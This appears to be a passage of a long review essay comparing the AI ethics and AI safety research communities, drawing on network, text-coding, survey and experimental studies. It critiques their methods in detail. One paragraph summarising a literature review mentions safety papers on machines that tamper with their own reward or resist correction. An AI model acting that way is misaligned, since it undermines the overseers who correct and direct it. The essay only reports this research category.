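*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to describe a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and in which a fairly small group has great influence on policy. To reduce the risk that everyone comes to think alike, it proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their own methods, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes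 a similar trade-off, in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed widely, mostly over how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. The danger of uniform thinking is therefore easy to overstate, but their disagreement is compatible with the shared reading and donors that Ahmed describes, because a group can argue fiercely about a question while few of its members ask whether it is the right one.

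When someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, the post drew three comments, none of which discussed the findings. One complained that the introduction was hard to read and never stated the main point, another replied that the person posting had not written the paper, and the third was about formatting. One thread proves very little, but it is a clear example of a community not engaging with research about itself.

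### The missing study of AI ethics

Ahmed and colleagues say they do not explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Close networks, a canon of shared books and a reliance on reputation are common in academic life, so without a similar study of AI ethics it is hard to say which of these traits distinguish AI safety. Research on AI ethics tends to examine the field's principles more than its donors and careers. *Lost in Translation* (2026), for example, draws on interviews with 14 experts about how values such as fairness and privacy change meaning between cultures.

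The editors of the special issue unintentionally provide some evidence of a division. Burrell, who accepts the label of AI ethics for her own community, told Hendrix that papers about power in the AI industry were having trouble finding a venue. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had told contributors not to name power, or had found their work too negative about the community. He added that even interdisciplinary computing venues put pressure on people who criticise the field. So the editors collected the papers, took account of the earlier reviews and had the contributors review one another's work.

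Ahmed found something similar on the safety side. Both groups met resistance in established venues and built their own, where sympathetic colleagues judged the results. Unlike most forum posts, the First Monday papers went through a form of peer review and appeared in an established journal. But a reader who distrusts safety research because insiders assess it has some reason to be careful with this issue of the journal too.

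The resemblance doesn't extend to money. AI ethics has no recorded donor comparable to the one in AI safety who could pay for professors' teaching, fellowships in Congress and million-dollar prizes at the same time. Companies have funded ethics work, and Gebru co-led a team of ethics researchers at Google until her dispute with the company in 2020. But such a team depends on a single employer, which can remove its leaders, whereas the safety community survived the loss of a major donor. These unequal resources are the best-documented difference between the fields, but they don't show that the fields have different goals.

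### Interviews with researchers in 2026

Bo and colleagues come closest to asking both sides the same questions. They surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human subjects. They sorted the researchers by type of work into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative groups. The technical group corresponds only roughly to mainstream safety research, since 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area.

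The researchers differed mainly over evidence. Technical researchers valued studying people directly less than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated with other disciplines less than everyone else. One technical interviewee suspected that qualitative results were easier to manipulate than numbers. Cost also discourages studying people directly. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, while another estimated that computational work cost under $1,000 per paper.

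Status also matters. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted only better benchmark scores and general intelligence, planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would say she was doing "'woman' research". These accounts from inside technical departments help to explain how a boundary between fields can last without anyone defending it in principle.

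The technical, sociotechnical and governance groups largely agreed about the risks themselves. Participants rated four scenarios and, on average, ranked biased decisions and human extinction as the two most serious. The groups did not differ significantly on this, although governance researchers thought the harms were closer. A normative researcher said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

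This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the division does not depend on conflicting aims, but the sample makes that result more likely. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which, as its name indicates, wants both groups. Someone who shares Bender's view of people who warn about extinction would probably not attend. Not all the attendees were impressed. One said that the safety groups "have money and presence", and another said that the attempts to connect the two fields were superficial and hadn't quite worked that year.

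### Reasons to leave the fields apart

Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, can see advantages in the alternatives. They distinguish four ways in which the two sides can treat each other:

- Radical confrontation, where one side tries to discredit the other.
- Disengagement, where one side refuses to discuss the other's arguments.
- Compartmentalized coexistence, where they share conferences and committees but avoid their disagreements.
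- Critical bridging, where they set out their disagreements and look for work they can do together.

Confrontation can expose whose evidence people treat as authoritative and who decides which problems deserve funding. Disengagement can protect research budgets from political fights. Coexistence lets people appear united to regulators, but it also makes it easy to deflect criticism by mentioning the other side's concerns while changing nothing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to study whether the communities themselves could or should be bridged, partly because the two communities have different sources of funding.

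Differences in funding strengthen the case for separation, because when a rich field merges with a poorer one, the rich one is likely to set the terms. Bo and colleagues fear "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human subjects to make a technical evaluation look valid. Ethicists could similarly fear, on a larger scale, that bias will become one item on a safety checklist while the same people still decide what to build.

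A proposal from two safety advocates shows how this could happen with good intentions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining the field as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They find this definition simple and appealing, although it conflicts with how many safety researchers talk. Under it, a study of biased hiring software would count as AI safety, and its author might have a better claim on safety funding. But her field, which has its own founders and conferences, would become a branch of one she had perhaps spent years criticising.

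Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separation leads researchers in each field to reinvent ideas the other already has, and that problems between the two may go unstudied. An ethicist might accept those drawbacks because she expects the richer field to dominate any partnership. Her objection would then be about power, and it could be a good one even if both fields had the same goals.

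## What publication records show about separation and overlap

Publication records cover thousands of researchers, so they can show how often people in AI ethics and AI safety work together, which interviews with a few dozen people can't. Co-authorship shows who works with whom, and a paper's text shows what its authors study and whether they discuss the other field. Papers are a poorer guide to what their authors believe.

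### Sorting papers and authors by keyword

Roytburg and Miller started with the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, two (FAccT and AIES) cover ethics, and a smaller one covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they have not passed peer review. Excluding them probably removed more safety work than ethics work.

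They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". This left 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword, many of them irrelevant. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the ethics list caught 80 percent of the real ethics papers but had a false-positive rate of 56 percent. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to keep only papers whose main topic was ethics or safety, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

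Roytburg and Miller used the language model to decide whether a paper stayed in the collection, and keywords to assign its field. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed, and the rest divided almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics. They scored authors in the same way, using all the papers each had written.

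They then dropped everyone with a single paper, 78 percent of the authors, because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained, 27.0 percent were pure safety, 22.0 percent pure ethics and 51.0 percent mixed.

A mixed majority is weaker evidence than it appears that many people hold both concerns, because a researcher with nine papers on fairness and one on jailbreaking counts as mixed, just like a colleague who divides her time equally. Some keywords are also weak signs of a field. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper about validating a questionnaire could count as mixed.

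A rough calculation shows how the 51 percent compares with chance. About 45 percent of the papers are pure safety and 46 percent pure ethics. Someone who picked two papers at random would have about a 20 percent chance of getting two safety papers and a 21 percent chance of getting two ethics papers, leaving a 59 percent chance of counting as a mixed author. With three papers, the chance of being mixed would be about 81 percent. So the real authors cross between the fields less than chance would produce, but far more than they would if the camps were strictly separate.

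### What the 83.1 percent measures

The 83.1 percent is the network's overall homophily, the share of co-authorship links that stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5 percent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for links involving an ethics researcher. The three figures are consistent if there are only two groups, even though the overall figure is higher than both of the others.

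Suppose that 100 links join a safety author to an ethics author. If 73.5 percent of the links involving safety authors stay within safety, about 277 links join two safety authors, because 277 is 73.5 percent of 377. By the same reasoning, about 214 links join two ethics authors. Of the 591 links in total, 491, or 83.1 percent, join authors from the same field. The overall figure is higher because each cross-field link lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total.

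The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, the nine other sets of homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report. They therefore seem to have counted only two groups and left out mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the total. This is an inference, because they don't explain in the main text or the appendix how they treated mixed authors.

They are more likely to have put each mixed author in whichever field supplied more of her keywords than to have ignored every link that involves a mixed author. If they had ignored those links, the 83.1 percent would describe fewer than half of the authors in the network. There would also be no cross-field links left, and homophily would be 100 percent. This follows from their definitions, because a pure safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never written one with a safety keyword.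 Every paper in the collection has at least one keyword, so these two authors can't have written any of them together.

If so, the 83.1 percent figure covers everyone in the network but doesn't capture much of the mixing. An author with 55 percent safety keywords would count as a safety researcher, and any paper written with a pure safety researcher would count as work within one field. Roytburg and Miller write that these collaborations join people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own count most of the authors are mixed.

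The method itself also produces part of the homophily, because a joint paper counts toward both coauthors' scores and its keywords pull them in the same direction. Among pairs of authors with two papers each, one of them joint, roughly 60 percent would end up on the same side even if each author's other paper came from a random field, compared with 50 percent of pairs of strangers.

Roytburg and Miller tested their result by keeping the network fixed and shuffling the authors' labels at random. This also removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so the comparison exaggerates how much people choose colleagues from their own field. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's label. The real figure would probably still be well above chance, because 83 percent is far above 60, but nobody can say by how much without running that test.

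The study also includes a second network, which links two papers if they share an author. Homophily there is lower, at 71.2 percent overall. On the same reconstruction, about 29 percent of the links join a safety paper to an ethics paper, which means the same person worked on both. This is the best evidence in the study that people cross between the fields. A few people may account for many of these links, though, since a single author with five papers in each field creates 25 of them.

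### Short paths and busy people

Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the two fields are. Two authors who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two authors who share only a co-author are two steps apart. The table gives the percentage of pairs connected by a chain of each length.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One author from each field |
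|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 steps | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 steps | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

If the labels had nothing to do with who worked with whom, 21.5 percent of cross-field pairs would be within five steps of each other. The actual figure, 16.9 percent, is significantly lower, and Roytburg and Miller treat the gap as confirmation of the schism. But only 15.0 percent of ethics pairs are that close, so ethics researchers are, on average, within five steps of a larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

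From these numbers, safety appears to be a fairly dense community and ethics a looser one. Ethics authors may be so far apart because their field draws on law, philosophy and sociology, where people often write alone or publish in journals the study did not cover. Either way, distance in this network is weak evidence of a rift between the fields.

A few people connect much of safety and ethics research, but mostly because of the overall shape of the collaboration network. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent, because prolific authors with many collaborators connect any two groups. When they instead rewired the links at random, keeping each author's number of links the same, it fell to 38.3 percent. Only about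 five points of the concentration therefore come from the division between safety and ethics.

The paper calls the connection fragile because the top 1 percent's share of paths drops to zero when the 100 busiest authors are removed, but that share also drops to zero in both random comparisons. Removing the 400 busiest authors raises homophily from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, which is better evidence that prominent people account for a disproportionate share of the connections between the two fields.

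According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the bridging connections, but in the results the top 5 percent of authors account for 88.1 percent, compared with 86.4 percent when labels are shuffled. The abstract that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 still refers to papers, but no longer includes the warning that removing a few authors or papers dramatically increases segregation.

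### How often each field discusses the other

Researchers can discuss each other's work without writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the text of 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two ethics conferences and a collection of safety papers. They wanted to know how many fit each of the four modes described earlier: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence and bridging.

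To measure this, they scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. A passing citation scores 2, and a paper needs a major thread on those positions, or on the tensions between the two fields, to score 3. Integration is how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields into one frame. A paper scores 3 if it argues explicitly that the concerns are connected. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high. The counts below leave out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

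| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |

Of the papers, 95.4 percent are disengaged, 59 bridge the fields and 32 confront the other side. The disengaged papers include those that never mention the other field, such as a proof of a theorem about fairness that doesn't discuss AI safety. An ethics paper on how companies train chatbots on human feedback, a standard safety technique, is also classed as disengaged, because the scoring instructions don't count shared topics or methods as engagement. The 95.4 percent figure therefore shows that few papers discuss the relationship between the fields, but the papers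 may still have topics and methods in common.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, did the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves, made up of all 172 that the model had placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had classed as disengaged. They compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading here, because two judges who each called 95 percent of papers disengaged without reading them would still agree about 90 percent of the time.

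Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is only fair to moderate agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Afterwards kappa was 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained in the rare modes. The earlier figures are a better guide to how far independent readers would agree, because the two had not yet seen the model's reasons, even though those reasons may well have pointed to passages they had missed.

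The check was also better at catching papers the model had wrongly put in a rare mode than at finding those it had missed. It included 100 disengaged papers, about 3 percent of those the model put in that category. Even if the model was right about all 100, up to 3 percent of the category could plausibly belong in a rare mode, which would be about 100 papers. The share of papers outside disengagement would then rise from under 5 percent to nearly 8. The exact counts in the table are therefore shaky, especially the smaller ones, but errors of this size would not change the main result.

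The study found little open conflict between the two communities. Only 32 of more than 3,500 papers are confrontational, and papers that don't address the other community are about a hundred times more common. However, conference papers are more polite than social media posts, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they didn't cover social media or the forums where much AI safety discussion takes place. The two communities that Aaronson says "despise each other" may do so mostly in places the study didn't cover.

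Most of the confrontation comes from ethics papers, which are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright. This is the first count to support Häggström's impression that ethicists do most of the complaining, but only 1.5 percent of the ethics papers are confrontational. One of them argues that worries about losing control of AI assume that systems work, when many deployed systems don't.

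About 40 percent of safety papers mention ethics, while 25 percent of ethics papers mention safety, but most of these mentions are superficial. The most common form of deeper engagement in safety papers is coexistence, where a paper presents ethical concerns alongside its own without addressing the disagreements. Among papers that mention the other field, similar shares bridge the two, at 4.8 percent for ethics and 5.4 percent for safety.

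### The topics both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find much more overlap in subject matter. They sorted the risks that ethics papers discuss into 60 categories and the risks that safety papers discuss into 56, then looked for papers from one field that fit the other field's categories. They made these labels without an independent check, so the categories reflect their judgement.

Transparency and evaluation are two large areas of overlap, though the two sides want transparency for different purposes. Researchers in both fields complain about badly specified benchmarks, test questions that leak into training data, and metrics that don't suit their purpose. Ethics researchers use evaluation mainly to look for unfair outcomes, while safety researchers look for poor performance, misuse or dangerous capabilities.

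Researchers in both fields also worry about weak governance. Ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable for a harm, while safety researchers tend to ask how to keep a system reliable from design to retirement. Both groups examine the same openly released models, but accountability is prominent in the ethics papers and misuse in the safety papers.

Value learning is the shared topic that brings the fields into the most direct contact. It covers methods for finding out what people want and getting a system to act on it. About 30 percent of the bridging papers work on moral reasoning and a quarter on reward modelling, which turns human preferences into a training signal. Each topic appears in only about 10 percent of the disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper uses a safety technique to pursue an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow. The confrontational papers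 also concentrate on value learning, but some of them express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

About 20 percent of the disengaged papers deal with robustness engineering, which keeps a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. A similar gap may exist for fairness. Papers that engage with the other field mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but they contribute fewer methods for reducing it. The differences are not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that people connect the fields more by discussing values and governance than by developing technical methods.

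Some of the connections between the two fields are conflicts. The bridging, coexisting and confrontational papers include a warning that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend studying how each field's safeguards interfere with the other's, and who is harmed when they do.

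The two literatures also show signs of converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the papers' wording year by year and found that the two collections are becoming more alike, mostly because safety papers have become more similar to the average ethics paper. But they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### How much of safety research is about extinction

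In their 2025 review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that safety researchers mostly work on present systems. If so, the two fields would have more in common. The review searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They read 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

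"AI Safety for Everyone" sorts the papers it reviews into eight kinds of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. The smallest covers undesirable behaviour, including machines that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and only some of its papers discuss existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh later said that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

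The review is good evidence against the idea that AI safety is only speculation about superintelligence. But its breadth comes partly from its search terms, which can pick up work by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, such as those who make image classifiers less sensitive to bad labels. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh partly guarded against this by excluding papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI. They also acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all the discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where extinction comes up far more often. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it missed most of the research that followed ChatGPT.

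Even if the review describes safety research correctly, it doesn't show that the field is much closer to ethics. A paper on mislabelled data concerns present systems but has little to do with discrimination or exploited workers. Robustness makes up a large part of the safety research in the review, and the later study found no bridging there. The review therefore better supports the claim that there are more than two groups, since engineers who work on reliability fit neither the ethics nor the safety stereotype.

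### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), where Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants, held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's Paris headquarters, according to ICT4Peace, which took part. The second was at UNESCO in Paris in 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy among the speakers at a session on AI, human values and social norms.

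AAAI, which co-sponsors AIES, handles the IASEAI proceedings, so researchers from both fields can publish there without choosing between an ethics conference and a general one. Roytburg and Miller published their study in the proceedings of the second IASEAI conference. They praise IASEAI as a first step but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Attendees can therefore go to different sessions and leave with the same collaborators they had before.

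Roytburg and Miller would go further and require technical and social scientists to write papers together for some workshops, with reviewers from both backgrounds. This would certainly lower homophily, but partly because the collaboration would be mandatory, so later studies would need another way to tell whether the two sides had learned from each other. They also propose tests that would require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly at the same time. This is promising because it addresses engineering work, where almost nobody connects the two fields.

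### Shared topics, separate colleagues

AI ethics and AI safety can share topics even if their researchers rarely write papers together. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher may use the same technique for explaining a model, but publish at different conferences with their usual colleagues and never discuss each other's field. A study that counts topics would find overlap in their work, while one that counts co-authors or discussion of the other field would find separation.

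Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They also attribute the separation to the quarrel over distraction and to engineers' complaints that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to implement, but they have no data on people's motives. Researchers with no opinion on either dispute may simply write papers with colleagues who work nearby.

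The way researchers sort papers affects how much separation they find. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that there is no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assign a paper to a field by where they found it, while Roytburg and Miller use its keywords. An interpretability paper at FAccT would count as ethics for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, but could count as safety or mixed for Roytburg and Miller, who include "interpretability" in their list of safety words. Under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini find appealing, which includes all research on reducing harm from AI, both collections would be safety research, leaving no boundary to measure.

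Sorting papers and authors into two groups can make the fields look further apart than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they assumed a binary division to keep the data manageable, and they excluded work that calls itself sociotechnical AI safety, the most obvious place to look for papers that span both fields. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned authors with mixed publication records to one field or the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection also draws on large company laboratories, including those of Google and Meta, and it contains papers such as *Consistency Models*, which is about generating images in fewer steps. The absence of AI ethics from such a paper is not evidence of how safety researchers regard ethicists.

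Keywords can also have the opposite effect, since a stray "validation" or "transparency" can get a specialist classified as a mixed author. Placing authors on a continuous scale would avoid both problems and, unlike sorting them into three categories, would show whether most cluster at the two ends or spread out between them.

Both studies also lack a comparison with other fields. Computer vision and language processing, for example, have their own conferences and methods, but nobody describes them as hostile camps. If 83 percent of co-authorship links stayed within each of those fields, and 95 percent of their papers ignored the other, the figures for ethics and safety would reflect ordinary specialisation. If vision and language researchers mixed much more, the case for a real divide would be stronger.

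## Surveys and experiments on whether the two concerns compete

Publication records show that most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety collaborate within their own field, but they don't show whether one field's success harms the other. Two groups that rarely work together can still compete for the same grants, news coverage and legislators' time. According to the distraction claim, attention to extinction risk takes these resources away from people whom AI already harms. In 2023 many people asserted this and others denied it, mostly without evidence.

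### A fixed pool or a spillover

Häggström describes two ways that attention to AI safety might affect AI ethics. In one, the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, so ethics loses whatever attention safety gains. In the other, attention to safety makes people more interested in the whole subject, and some of the new interest goes to ethics. If enough does, ethics ends up better off.

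Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles a month about the dangers of AI, eight on present harms and two on extinction, and an open letter then makes extinction a popular topic. If the pool of attention is fixed, the paper still publishes ten articles, but six are now about extinction and four about present harms. If interest in extinction spills over to present harms, the paper publishes twenty articles, ten on each subject. Present harms then get ten articles instead of eight, although their share has fallen from 80 to 50 percent.

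An ethicist who looks at the share of this newspaper's AI coverage devoted to present harms and a safety advocate who looks at the total amount could disagree even though both have their numbers right. The share matters more if the worry is that readers will get the wrong idea of which danger is bigger, while the total matters more to someone who wants a reporter to investigate the next wrongful arrest. If the share falls from 80 to 50 percent, total coverage of present harms still increases as long as the paper's AI coverage grows by more than 60 percent.

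Even if the total rises, the letter may have reduced coverage of present harms. Suppose that without the letter, a popular new chatbot would have raised coverage to 15 articles, 12 of them on present harms. The ten that appeared are two more than before but two fewer than there would have been, so a before-and-after count would show only the gain.

Both models could also be right about different things. A reader can start worrying about a second danger without giving up the first, but a front page has one lead story and a committee has limited sitting days. Most of the tests so far have studied readers.

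### Experiments on readers

Friedrich ran an early test in 2023, as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Friedrich asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias, varying which came first. Students who started with safety considered bias no less important and were no less willing to fund research on it. They were more supportive of policies against bias, with a standardised effect of 0.23. Starting with bias made no significant difference to views on safety. Concern about one problem was positively correlated with concern about the other (0.28). Friedrich concluded that the two causes were "memetic allies, rather than rivals".

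A sample of 82 students is small for these conclusions. Three questions asked in two directions make six tests, and six independent tests have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. With roughly 41 students in each order, Friedrich could reliably have detected only a fairly large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest distraction effect. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. People who have just told a researcher that one danger of AI is serious may also feel they should say the same about the next.

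Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a far larger test, with 10,800 participants in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All participants were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

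Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years and how great their impact would be. Reading about catastrophe increased people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is correct, the same headlines should lower their ratings of immediate harms.

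| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of headlines about catastrophe | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
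| How great would the impact be? | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How great would the impact be? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only one of the seven effects is clearly significant after the correction, and it goes against the distraction claim.

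The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the threshold. It is roughly equivalent to four in ten people rating the impact of immediate harms one point lower. The third experiment didn't reproduce it. That experiment's 95 percent range, calculated here from the published figures, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a drop that large. But the second experiment asked each participant about one immediate harm, chosen at random, while the third asked everyone about all of them, so the tests weren't identical. Hoes and Gilardi report in their results no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than their title.

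Their study is still strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less worried about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a newspaper replaces stories about immediate harms with stories about extinction. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing shows the effect of adding stories, so a better test of replacement is to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms.

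Ratings also don't make participants choose between dangers, since anyone can give every danger a 9. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they took the question literally, because human extinction would have a greater impact than almost anything. They may have rated immediate harms so high that the scale left little room above them. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes and let them sign a petition for responsible AI. These measures come closer to making people choose, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

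In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Her claim allows for different results with heavier exposure. In her experiment, conducted in early 2024, participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate, the danger of losing control of AI was in the headlines all week and caught the attention of many non-experts. Nobody has repeated the experiment since then.

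Concern about present harms might also spill over into concern about safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They come from advocacy organisations and wanted to know which message works, so they did not test whether one concern displaced the other. If they are right, though, safety advocates who want public support for regulation would do well to talk about the harms that ethicists study.

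### Surveys that ask about both

Surveys can show how many people hold both concerns before they see a headline, but few are set up to do so. The correlation between the two concerns would be the most useful figure, and Friedrich's is a rare example. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) had 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts rate the same list of possible developments, including AI that "destroys humanity". But its table gives the average for each item, which doesn't show whether the same people hold both concerns. If half the public rated bias 10 and extinction 0 and the other half did the opposite, the averages would be the same as if everyone had rated both at 5, even though only the first public would be split into two camps.

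Before the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety became well known, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) surveyed two groups of 98 and 86 AI researchers about existential risk, economic inequality, and oppression and discrimination. The largest recent surveys give very different impressions of what AI researchers think, mainly because their questions differ.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take a survey, and received 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks.

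The same figures would also make a poor case for AI ethics. Bias was the main worry of 4.5 percent, privacy of 4.0 percent and inequality of 3.8 percent, so if extinction is a fringe concern at 3.4 percent, bias is hardly more central. Another 4.0 percent worried most about alignment and control, the main subject of AI safety. The most common answer, malicious use, belongs to neither camp in particular, since it covers both deepfake fraud and terrorism with a virus.

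Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future systems. She also found that the proportion was about the same in universities and industry.

When a survey asks researchers for only their greatest worry, even a widely shared worry can get a low percentage. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave the same researchers a list of possible negative impacts, 77 percent ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025), but only 8.8 percent named it as their greatest worry. So the 3.4 percent figure for extinction as the greatest worry doesn't measure how many researchers worry about extinction, let alone how many worry about both extinction and bias.

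AI Impacts, a research organisation interested in existential risk, has asked the question differently since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports AI Impacts' fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey covered 1,580 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

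The same researcher might give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, perhaps because she thinks the catastrophe is a long way off. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey didn't expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people until 2042.

Critics dislike the wording of the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the previous survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the estimates are too high. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less and less. Coxon says people there are seriously afraid, so their absence might make the estimates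 too low. About 10 percent of those invited to the 2024 survey responded, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from about 4 percent of the people they invited, so neither sample is conclusive.

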